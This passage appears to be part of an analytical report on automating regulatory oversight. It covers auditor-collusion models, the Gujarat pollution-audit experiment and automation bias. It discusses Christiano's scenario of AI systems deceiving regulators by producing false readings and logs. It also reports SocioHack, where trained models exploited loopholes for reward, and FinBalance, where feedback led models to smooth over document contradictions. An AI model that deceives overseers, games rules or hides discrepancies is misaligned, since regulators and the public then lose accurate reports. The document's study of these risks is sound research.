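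Caputo also says his proposal would fail unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If a system becomes ten times as complex and an audit costs twice as much, an agency can probably keep up. If the audit costs ten times as much, an agency with a fixed budget can check only a tenth of what it used to, and the dossier becomes just more paperwork. He expects costs to grow more slowly, because checking an answer generally takes less work than producing it and agencies can reuse a good audit across many decisions, but agencies will have to try the proposal to find out whether he is right.

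### Whether the replies survive the end of the story

Rerunning a program shows how it handles a record, but not whether the record is true. The regulator's software could respond correctly in tests on thousands of altered readings and still have passed the factory on a false figure of 190. An investigator needs genuine minute-by-minute readings and a genuine maintenance log to expose the false flags. At the end of Christiano's story, the systems under suspicion also produce the readings and the log, so every rerun produces the same false pass.

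Looking inside the system might help. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to read a model's reasoning from its internal activity, which nobody can do with a brain, though he accepts that people cannot interpret most of that activity yet. If they succeed, a regulator could look for signs that a system was hiding something even when its reports showed no problems. But if only another AI system can do the reading, the regulator would again have to choose between auditors it cannot judge.

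Direct physical measurement is less vulnerable to this problem. Rost notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as those they inspect. Similarly, a technician with a trusted instrument can measure nitrogen oxides at a factory's chimney even if nobody understands how the factory works. Christiano imagines people taking a factory apart, finding masses of incomprehensible machinery, and being unable to tell whether it makes widgets or weapons. That would defeat an inspector who doesn't know what to look for, but not one measuring a quantity the law has already defined.

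The argument is therefore much stronger against open-ended duties, such as preventing new kinds of market abuse, than against numerical limits. Checking those limits still requires people outside the automated system to build, calibrate and read some of the instruments. Expense need not prevent this. Christiano thought that, at the end of his story, sensor networks and occasional expensive audits would not be slowing people down very much.

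A regulator can also switch off a system it doesn't understand. Christiano's characters could have done so for a long time, but they feared becoming militarily irrelevant. The FCA would face no comparable risk if it suspended a market-surveillance agent, as long as it still employed people who could do the work.

A more immediate danger may be that people stop checking while they still can. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that power tends to move to whoever selects the evidence and drafts the decision, even if someone else signs it. Under China's Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders past a slow bureaucracy. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to show the emperor some reports first and delay others, so they no longer needed to forge anything. At the Approver level in the Mills Review, an official would be in a similar position to the emperor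 if software chose the evidence and wrote the draft. She could reconstruct the case from the original records, but approving the draft would be much quicker.

Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. This could mean that such governments deal with failures internally and out of public view, or that they have fewer failures. A count of public reports cannot distinguish the two. That would require rechecking approved cases for unreported failures.

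## Formal models of collusion, complexity and shared error

Rechecking approved cases can uncover failures that an agency has missed or hidden. It can also prevent some of them, because an auditor who expects a second look has more reason to be honest. Economists have built formal models of how much difference rechecking makes, and of how a check can fail even when nobody takes a bribe. These models start with assumptions about what each party knows, wants and can do, and derive how the parties would behave. The results follow from those assumptions, which may not hold for a particular regulator.

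### Tirole's supervisor

Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions within an organisation may considerably reduce both supervision and communication. The 1986 journal version became the standard model of collusion. In the model, a principal wants work done but cannot see how productive the agent is, so a productive agent can work less hard and blame bad conditions for the modest output. The principal hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof of the agent's productivity. The supervisor can hide the proof but cannot forge it.

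If the supervisor finds proof that the agent is making little effort, the agent will pay her to say she found nothing. The principal cannot tell that she is lying, because she often does find nothing. To prevent the bribe, the principal has to pay her at least as much for the proof as the agent could offer to hide it.

In the factory example, the regulator is the principal, the company is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. A simplified condition shows when the auditor will report a breach that she has found. It is an illustration rather than Tirole's own formula, and the numbers are invented. Let *G* be the company's gain if the breach stays hidden, and *k* the share of that gain that can reach the auditor. The share is less than one because a secret payment is costly to disguise and no court will enforce it. If she tells the truth, she earns a reward *r*. If she lies, there is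 a chance *q* that a back-check exposes her, and she then pays a fine *F*. Honesty pays if

*r* + *qF* ≥ *kG*.

Suppose that *G* is 100, *k* is 0.6, *q* is 0.2 and *F* is 200. The company can offer her up to 60, and the fine she expects for lying is 40, so a reward of 20 is enough to keep her honest. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Case | Smallest reward that keeps the auditor honest |
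|---|---|
| As above | 20 |
| No back-checks | 60 |
| Back-checks, but they miss half of the hidden breaches | 40 |
| An honest report costs her future work from the company worth 30 | 50 |
| The chance of a back-check rises to 30% | 0 |

Back-checks also help with a problem that Tirole excluded by assumption. If the auditor can forge a bad reading, a reward for reporting breaches gives her a reason to invent them. She would earn 60 for each false accusation without back-checks, but with them she would earn 20 and expect to pay 40 in fines, as long as the fine also applies to false alarms. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested back-checks and new pay arrangements on real pollution auditors.

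The condition treats *k* as a fixed number, which is probably too simple. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, the cost of a side deal depends on the stakes and the accuracy of the supervision. A regulator that bought better sensors might therefore change *k* as well as the number of breaches found, so it could not work out the effect by changing one number in the formula.

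A company may also pay an auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. This is mildly encouraging for automated monitoring, which costs little to run once built. However, someone could still pay to have a particular emission left off the list of what it monitors.

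### Influence without a bribe

Nolan McCarty models a regulator's dependence on the industry's information in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. Only the firm knows much about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants.

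A tougher agency may not solve this problem. When the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. Suppose the factory's engineers could find a cheap way to cut emissions from 190 to 120 by studying the burner. If the firm expects the agency to respond by lowering the limit to 120, it may not pay for the study, and the agency would then never learn that the lower limit was feasible.

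Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* reaches a related result with a different model, in which an industry can spend money to change the regulator's preferences. Some of that spending only buys influence, while some also produces information that improves policy. The prospect of influence can lead the industry to produce more information, so a regulator that nobody can influence may know less. Both results suggest that a regulator that keeps its distance from industry needs another source of knowledge, such as its own engineers and instruments, though neither shows that capture is harmless.

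A regulator may be unable to follow the industry's arguments even when it receives them. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models a regulator deciding whether to tighten the rules for a bank. In the paper's numerical example, half of all banks are good and have an 80% chance of staying out of trouble. The other half are bad and have a 20% chance. The bank knows which kind it is, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator will leave the rules unchanged only if the bank is at least 60% likely to be good.

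The bank can try to persuade the regulator with an argument, such as a study or a stress test. Hakenes and Schnabel represent arguments as balls in an urn, green for those against regulation and red for those in favor. A good bank's urn is 80% green and a bad bank's is 20% green. The bank pays for each draw, puts the red balls back and shows the regulator a green one. Since even a bad bank has some green balls, a green ball is only weak evidence that the bank is good. But a bad bank needs about four times as many draws to find one, so it more often decides the search isn't worth the cost.

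Each argument also has a level of complexity between 0 and 1, and the bank in the example can understand arguments up to 0.7. A regulator who understands everything accepts only arguments above 0.432. This narrower range makes an acceptable argument harder to find, which deters more bad banks than good ones; the regulator doesn't value complexity itself. By Hakenes and Schnabel's formula, about 99% of good banks and 66% of bad banks then produce an acceptable argument, so even an expert regulator lets off most of the bad banks. These rates are just enough to raise the chance that a bank with an acceptable argument is good to 60%.

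Suppose a regulator can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If he is willing to admit this, he asks for simpler arguments and lowers his minimum to 0.232. His decisions are then exactly as good as the expert's, so in this model a lack of expertise does no harm by itself.

The harm comes from the regulator hiding that he doesn't understand. Hakenes and Schnabel assume that his future salary depends on how sophisticated he seems. An expert would either accept an argument or refute it, so a regulator who rejects one without refuting it reveals that he didn't understand it. If he accepts it, he may never be found out, since the bank may stay out of trouble and experts also approve some banks that fail. So if he values his reputation enough, he approves arguments he can't follow. Banks then have a reason to give him complex arguments that an expert would reject at once. As banks become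 more sophisticated, he follows fewer of the arguments he must appear to judge, and none once the bank's level of sophistication reaches 0.94. Eventually the banks he approves are hardly better than banks picked at random.

Hakenes and Schnabel suggest three remedies: simpler rules, a smaller gap in expertise and pay between banks and regulators, and protection for regulators' careers. A simpler rule might require a bank to hold a fixed amount of capital for each pound it lends, instead of an amount that depends on the bank's own model of its risks. Before the financial crisis, regulators approved such models, which allowed banks to reduce their capital to as little as 2% of their assets. Hakenes and Schnabel offer their own model to explain why the regulators agreed.

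The same approvals could have other explanations. The economist Martin Hellwig, who coined the phrase "regulatory capture by sophistication", thought regulators were so impressed by the banks' techniques that they forgot banks' interests differ from the public's. Job security might help a regulator who is bluffing, but it wouldn't help one who is sincerely impressed. A regulator might also have understood the argument and found it sound.

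Carpenter and Moss complain that studies of capture too often rely on good stories based on elegant models instead of rigorous evidence. They also criticize simplified models that make capture almost inevitable, and so make deregulation look like the only cure. The first criticism applies to Hakenes and Schnabel, who did not test their model on regulators' actual decisions. The second mostly does not apply to them, because capture disappears from their model once a regulator can safely admit that he doesn't understand.

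### When the supervisor is software

The honesty condition does not apply to a software auditor, because a program cannot spend a bribe or suffer from a fine. It still applies to the people who can change the software, such as an engineer at the supplier or the official who sets a threshold. They may also be able to collect far more in bribes than a human auditor could. If one altered threshold hides breaches at fifty factories, and each company would pay up to 60, the person who alters it could collect up to 3,000.

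This kind of fraud is also easier to detect. If each factory has a 20% chance of a back-check, a bribed auditor with one factory has an 80% chance of escaping. Someone who corrupts the software for all fifty is almost certain to face at least one back-check, as long as the inspector doesn't rely on the same software. The fine would then have to exceed 3,000, which a regulator could write into a supplier's contract but could hardly collect from an official. Fifty companies would also struggle to keep the arrangement secret.

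The models without bribes need less adjustment. Software has no career to protect, and a supplier could build a tool that refers a case to a person whenever it can't assess the evidence. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, admitting this limit is enough to prevent the harm. But the supplier wants its contract renewed, and a tool that refers a third of its cases may look worse than one that decides them all. The official who signs off on the tool's conclusions may also not want to admit that she can't follow them.

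McCarty's problem could recur through the training data. Suppose an agency trains its software on ten years of companies' records, in which companies often labelled burner faults as maintenance and nobody objected. The software would probably learn to treat them as maintenance too. The companies would have shaped the regulator's judgement without paying anyone, and perhaps without knowing how the agency would use their records.

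### Does principal-agent theory apply to AI?

These models treat the software as a tool that people may corrupt. In Christiano's story, the AI systems themselves deceive people. Researchers disagree about how much principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that includes Tirole's model, helps explain such deception. An agent whose work is hard to monitor can often earn more than the minimum needed to hire it. Economists call the extra an agency rent, and the auditor's reward of 20 is an example.

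The economist Robin Hanson used this idea to criticise Christiano's earlier scenario, in which AI systems become very good at hitting measurable targets and some come to seek influence. Hanson thought the scenario required enormous agency rents, for which he saw no support in the economic literature. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough. AI systems could grow richer from them while people also grew richer, and the damage would come later, if the systems used their wealth to compete with people or fight them. Principal-agent models can't settle the disagreement, because they estimate the size of the rents but don't predict what an agent will do with its wealth afterwards.

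The models also tend to assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett has pointed out that it is easy to write a model without this assumption, in which the principal rewards an outcome and unwittingly encourages a harmful way to achieve it. He suggests that economists may have neglected such models because the conclusion follows so easily. The danger is obvious, for example, if a regulator rewards software for reducing reported emissions and forgets that it can alter the sensors. It is harder to determine whether a regulator has overlooked something, and this cannot be done with a model.

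Models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent are also rare. Hakenes and Schnabel come close, since their regulator may understand less than the bank. But unlike Christiano's regulators, he knows which arguments he doesn't understand and can work out how often banks cheat.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI risk, objected that the theory assumes someone can enforce the contract, which may not be true of very powerful AI. One reply is that people would stop using systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. This seems right for a regulator that can cancel a supplier's contract and go back to human staff. It is less convincing for the countries in Christiano's story, which keep their systems running because their rivals do.

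Competition might also keep rents down. If several AI systems can do the same audit, a regulator can choose the cheapest, and software is much easier to copy than a trained auditor. But copies of one program share its mistakes, so a regulator that pays for audits from three copies may learn no more than it would from one.

### Shared error

Suppose that three auditors each miss 20% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss the same breach is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose that half the time they act as one, perhaps because they use the same supplier's software, and that the other half they are independent. When they act as one, they all miss 20% of breaches. Overall, all three miss 10.4%:

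0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%.

The three auditors would all miss 104 of 1,000 breaches instead of 8, although each is as accurate as before. Adding more auditors of the same kind would hardly help, because half the time they would still act as a single auditor. Even a hundred of them would all miss about 100 of the 1,000 breaches. Halving each auditor's error rate to 10% would cut the number that all three miss to about 50.

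A different kind of auditor can help even if it is less accurate. Suppose the regulator replaces one of the three with a technician who misses 40% of breaches but whose mistakes are independent of the software's. The two remaining auditors both miss 12% of breaches, and the technician misses 40% of those, so 4.8% escape all three, less than half of the original 10.4%. For the factory, a rough measurement at the chimney could reduce missed breaches more than a third careful reading of the company's file.

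The calculation is optimistic in assuming that breaches fall at random on the auditors' strong and weak points. A company that can buy the same software as its auditors can test a record before submitting it and learn which kinds of breach all three will miss. If it then commits only those kinds, the auditors will catch none of its breaches.

Nobody appears to have measured most of these quantities for an automated regulator. The missing figures include how many breaches the software misses, how often the regulator's software fails on the same cases as the auditor's or the company's, and how often officials approve conclusions they don't understand. Researchers have measured shared errors among language models, but the results may not apply to the records that regulators examine. An agency could estimate the first two figures by adding records of known breaches to the real ones and recording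 which checks miss each breach. The agency sets the chance of a back-check itself, so it could publish that figure. The share of a company's gain that could reach someone who changes the software would be much harder to measure, because everyone involved in such a payment has a reason to hide it.

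## Experiments with human auditors and reviewers

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants in western India. Under a scheme the state's High Court introduced in 1996, plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports a breach may lose a customer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the board changed this arrangement for about half of the plants in two regions, then measured the effects on the auditors' reports and on pollution.

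### The Gujarat experiment

The old system had strong safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the experiment, would have cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them.

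The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers picked each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- *Central payment.* The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
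- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants would get a visit.
- *Incentive pay.* In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

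Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors, so that they could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of that limit.

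| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. A cluster of reports just below a limit can arise without anyone lying, if plants spend only as much on filters as they need to comply or if a captured regulator set the limit at a level that plants already met. But in either case, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Auditors also booked their visits in advance, so some plants may have run cleaner that day, but this is unlikely to explain why so many readings were just under 150.

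Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported 29% of readings as legal when the back-checks showed they were not. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, but the auditors' reports for soot and dust still clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

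The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those furthest above the limits. The board rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit or cut off its power, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore mattered most to the worst polluters. The same reform would presumably have achieved much less if the regulator had punished nobody.

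Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and some probably depend on others to work. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with back-checks. If auditors were paid more but not back-checked, they could take the extra money and keep inventing readings. In terms of the honesty condition, the reform removed the threat of lost work, raised the reward and added a chance of exposure.

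Incentive pay for auditors began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules had been falling, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants just as the bonuses started. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time.

It is clearer that the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, with the same staff and instruments, and reported more breaches at the plants where the new rules applied.

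Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with auditors. The experiment also did not test software. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but had a reason not to report it. An official who reviews a program's advice may instead want to be right but be unable to tell when the program is wrong.

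### Deference to automated advice

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully as a result. Someone may follow a machine's bad advice despite evidence against it, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The official who never asks about the factory's mistaken pass makes the second kind of error.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for automation bias in survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, as participants seemed no more willing to follow the algorithm's prediction than the human expert's. The experiments compared two sources of advice, so the result doesn't mean that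 people ignore advice.

A second study repeated the test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a low prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

If reviewers behave like this, they can make an even-handed program unfair. Suppose a program wrongly gives low scores to ten teachers from the majority and ten from a minority. If reviewers correct the scores of eight majority teachers but only four minority teachers, two majority teachers and six minority teachers are left with wrong scores. The reviewers have corrected 12 of the 20 mistakes but introduced a bias that the program didn't have. However, a survey is only a rough guide to what officials do with real cases, and officials who expect scrutiny for discrimination may well behave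 differently.

More recent experiments test people who work with language models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 122 low-confidence questions, where a combined system would most need human judgement. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. When people saw the model's top two answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right but not meaningfully better on those it had got wrong, where they adopted an incorrect answer from the model more often than not. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

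*Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, also concludes that it is hard to give people useful help when they know that an AI system is usually but not always right.

A study of American court work found better results. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can request a default judgment, a win without a contest. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 such requests a year and have about four minutes on average to check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. Few defendants respond, so a mistaken approval is likely to stand, like the factory's mistaken pass.

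Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. They found defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, in 4% of cases, inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%, and errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment in 32%.

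They then built an assistant that uses language models to check a case against each requirement and recommend a finding. The assistant cites the passage or table in the court papers that supports each recommendation, and highlights it in the original document. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those who worked alone, and 25.9% faster. The gains were larger on the requirements that took the most searching through documents, with up to 62% fewer errors.

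This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but overall accuracy can also rise because reviewers defer to the assistant. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an unaided reviewer in 80. A reviewer who copies the assistant every time improves from 80 to 90 without catching any of its ten mistakes. That improvement may be reason enough for a court to choose the assistant over unaided staff, but the court could not claim on that basis that people are checking the software.

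### Green's objection to human oversight

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms in important decisions as long as a person has the final say. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 official documents that take this approach, including laws, bills and guidance. Some restrict only decisions made entirely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of the three reliably protects the public, because most research finds that people are bad at the oversight these policies require.

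If a law covers only fully automated decisions, an agency can avoid it by having someone click "approve". Officials can exercise discretion only if they know when the algorithm is wrong, and often they do not. In London, police officers overseeing a facial recognition system thought its matches were correct three times as often as they really were. American judges do often overrule software that recommends releasing defendants before trial, but mainly to keep more people in jail. They are also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

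Rules on meaningful oversight usually require officials to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. But in several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust the output more even when it was wrong, and automation bias has persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. Green objects that more disagreement doesn't help if people disagree in the wrong cases. An official could pass such a test by overruling one in ten recommendations at random, which would make a good system worse and leave most of a bad system's errors uncorrected.

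Green's larger complaint is that the promise of human review makes flawed systems acceptable. His example is the Wisconsin court's ruling on COMPAS, which relied on judges' discretion to make up for the tool's possible errors and biases. The court upheld the defendant's sentence on the ground that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than a judge's ability to ignore it.

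Human review also shifts blame from agencies to their staff. The Austrian employment service promoted an algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then answered criticism by calling it only a second opinion for staff to review. An agency that argues this way can take credit when the system works and blame a caseworker when it fails, even though the caseworker did not design the system or decide to buy it.

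Green doesn't want agencies to leave decisions entirely to software. He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Agencies have a reason to pick favourable evidence, so the value of this requirement would depend heavily on whether outsiders could repeat their tests.

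### When review works

The usual reply to Green is that review fails when an agency sets it up badly, and that reviewers do well if they have enough time, facts that don't come from the software, and the power to overrule it. The experiments support these three conditions to different degrees.

The experiments best support giving reviewers facts that are independent of the algorithm. Green notes an exception to the discouraging pattern in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The screeners probably had information about the family that the score did not reflect. The explanations that misled people in earlier experiments mostly described the algorithm's reasoning. Worledge and colleagues cite other research in which people relied less on wrong advice when the explanation led them to evidence they could check,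 and designed their assistant accordingly.

The assistant's citations lead to papers that the debt buyer filed. A reviewer can use them to confirm that the papers give a date of last payment and that a sworn declaration supports it, but not that the payment was made on that date. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers went to the plant and repeated the measurements.

Reviewers need the power to overrule decisions in order to correct them, but that power is not enough. The American judges had full power to overrule the software and, by Green's account, mostly used it badly. That judgement may be a little harsh, because the software leaves out some things a judge must consider, and an override that looks like an error may reflect one of them. But those omissions would not explain why judges treated people with the same score differently by race.

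None of these experiments isolates the effect of time. The law students in the court study had more time than court staff. Worledge and colleagues consider their test conservative for this reason, arguing that unaided staff with four minutes per case would do worse than unaided students, so the assistant should help them more. But people in a hurry may also accept the recommendation without checking the citations. The research assistants who audited the cases took an average of 14 minutes per case. Even if using the assistant saved reviewers a quarter of that time, careful reviews of 30,000 cases a year would take over 5,000 hours, compared with the roughly 2,000 hours the court now spends at four minutes per case.

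Good conditions for reviewers do not help when no reviewer sees a case, as with the firms that the FCA's agent would pass. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about AI in public services, though it did not test reviewers. The court assistant can flag the cases most likely to contain errors. If staff came to read only those, a defective case that was not flagged would get less scrutiny than it does today.

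The reply to Green leaves out the reviewer's own incentives, which made a large difference in Gujarat. An official who approves a draft fine in thirty seconds clears her queue and may never learn that the fine was wrong. An agency could borrow from Gujarat by assigning cases to reviewers at random and having a second person recheck a fifth of the cases, including some that the software had passed. The second person would gather the evidence again without seeing the software's advice, and the agency would reward reviewers for agreeing with that person's finding. Rewarding reviewers for speed, or for agreeing with the software, would encourage the same kind of unreliable report that Gujarat's plants used to buy.

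## Experiments with AI systems that follow rules, keep accounts and judge other systems

An agency that cannot rely on hurried officials to catch a program's mistakes may use AI for some of the checking. The companies it regulates can also use AI to plan around its rules and to keep the books it inspects. Researchers have tested AI systems in all these roles, though mostly in simulations or on exam-style questions.

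### Following rules

A company could train a model to earn as much as possible within the rules, without ever mentioning loopholes. To test whether such a model would find loopholes anyway, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory settings described in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. For 32 of these, they took real rules and removed the amendments that institutions had made to close loopholes. They planted loopholes in the other 40, made up of 20 invented rules in realistic settings and the same 20 rewritten for fictional worlds.

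The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever has earned it a reward. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads the rule, the scoring scheme and a list of loopholes already closed, then writes several plans.
2. A second language model works out which actions each plan involves, applies a fixed description of their effects, and calculates a score.
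3. A plan that uses a closed loophole earns nothing. The others earn more the better they score within the group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far.
4. When a plan exploits a new loophole, the system writes a patch to close it and adds the patch to the list for the next round.

On the historical rules, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of those amendments. Liu and colleagues compared it with three methods that produced the same number of plans without training the model.

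| Method | Historical loopholes found | Strategies that matched an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| All plans in one pass, with no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and altering earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |

The untrained model found more than half of the loopholes just by writing many plans, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. The historical loopholes are public knowledge, and the model may have read about some of them before the experiment. On the invented rules, training had no consistent advantage. The trained model found about 52% of the planted loopholes in both the realistic and the fictional settings, while the single pass found 44% and 61%, respectively. But training on the historical rules seemed to teach the model something general. The best version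 of that model beat the models trained directly on the invented rules by more than 15 points, although picking the best version probably overstates the gain.

When Liu and colleagues extended five settings from ten rounds to 100, scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes after earlier ones were patched. Some later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones but fitted the wording of the patch better. This was possible because the patch had banned the visible behaviour without removing the incentive. Making penalties 20 times as large delayed the first success but had little effect on how many loopholes the model eventually found. Real regulators would also be much slower than the simulation, which patches a loophole before the next round.

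A supplier's safeguards may not help much either. Models often refused when the researchers asked them directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to earn points. When asked to review its own loopholes, the trained model identified only 37% of them as exploitative.

These results depend heavily on one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which simulated the outcomes, scored them, and decided which strategies matched which amendments. Its matching decisions agreed with those of human annotators in 93 of 100 sampled cases, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may give too much credit to broad strategies. A plan that works in the simulation might also fail against a real agency that investigates or goes to court. The experiment provides better evidence that ordinary reward-seeking can lead to loopholes than it does of how much harm would result.

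Exploiting a loophole is evasion rather than capture. An agency could run a draft rule through the same process and have experts check the suspected loopholes before the rule takes effect. If the agency then left a serious loophole open, anyone investigating capture would have a record showing that the agency knew about it.

### Keeping accounts

In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software company, tested whether language models could keep a business's books over many months. Its test, AccountingBench, used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared the models with a human accountant. Closing the books for a month means checking the transactions against bank statements and other records, then settling the next month's starting balances.

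After one month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. Later, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, because mistakes in one month carried over into the next. An error of 1% a month, always in the same direction, would compound to almost 13% over a year. A company or regulator that tested a model for only one month could therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

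Penrose and DualEntry, both accounting software companies, had a commercial reason to show that general-purpose models aren't enough on their own. DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 tasks, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. In a later round, described in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), the best model still got about one task in six wrong.

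*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a university study, found similar weaknesses. It gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from made-up businesses. For each bundle, a model had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind each one, and produce a balance sheet. The best model, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right in 46% of cases. DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in 7%.

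Auditors need accurate citations as much as accurate totals. In a smaller set of cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right account and amount. Such an entry may be true, but an auditor who checks the citation will find documents that don't support it. Stronger instructions to cite correctly made almost no difference. Removing the irrelevant documents reduced the error rate by 26 percentage points, so the model's main difficulty seems to have been picking out the right evidence.

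Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. The correct response was to report it instead of producing a balance sheet. Across the six models, 80% of attempts noted that something was wrong, and 72% also correctly identified the kind of contradiction.

Tumpati and colleagues then tried an automatic check that showed a model where its balance sheet disagreed with its own entries and allowed one revision. In three models, this raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points. But it also lowered the rate at which the models identified contradictions in the documents, by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, although the last drop could be due to chance. The feedback led the models to make the figures agree even when the documents contained contradictions.

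A regulator could cause the same problem by automatically rejecting any return whose totals don't match. A company's software might respond by hiding a discrepancy that an inspector would have wanted to see. To avoid this, the regulator could accept returns with unresolved discrepancies marked, and not treat the mark itself as a breach.

FinBalance probably understates what the best AI systems can do, because GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and stronger models already existed. But its documents were clean text, whereas real companies' records have missing pages and handwritten notes.

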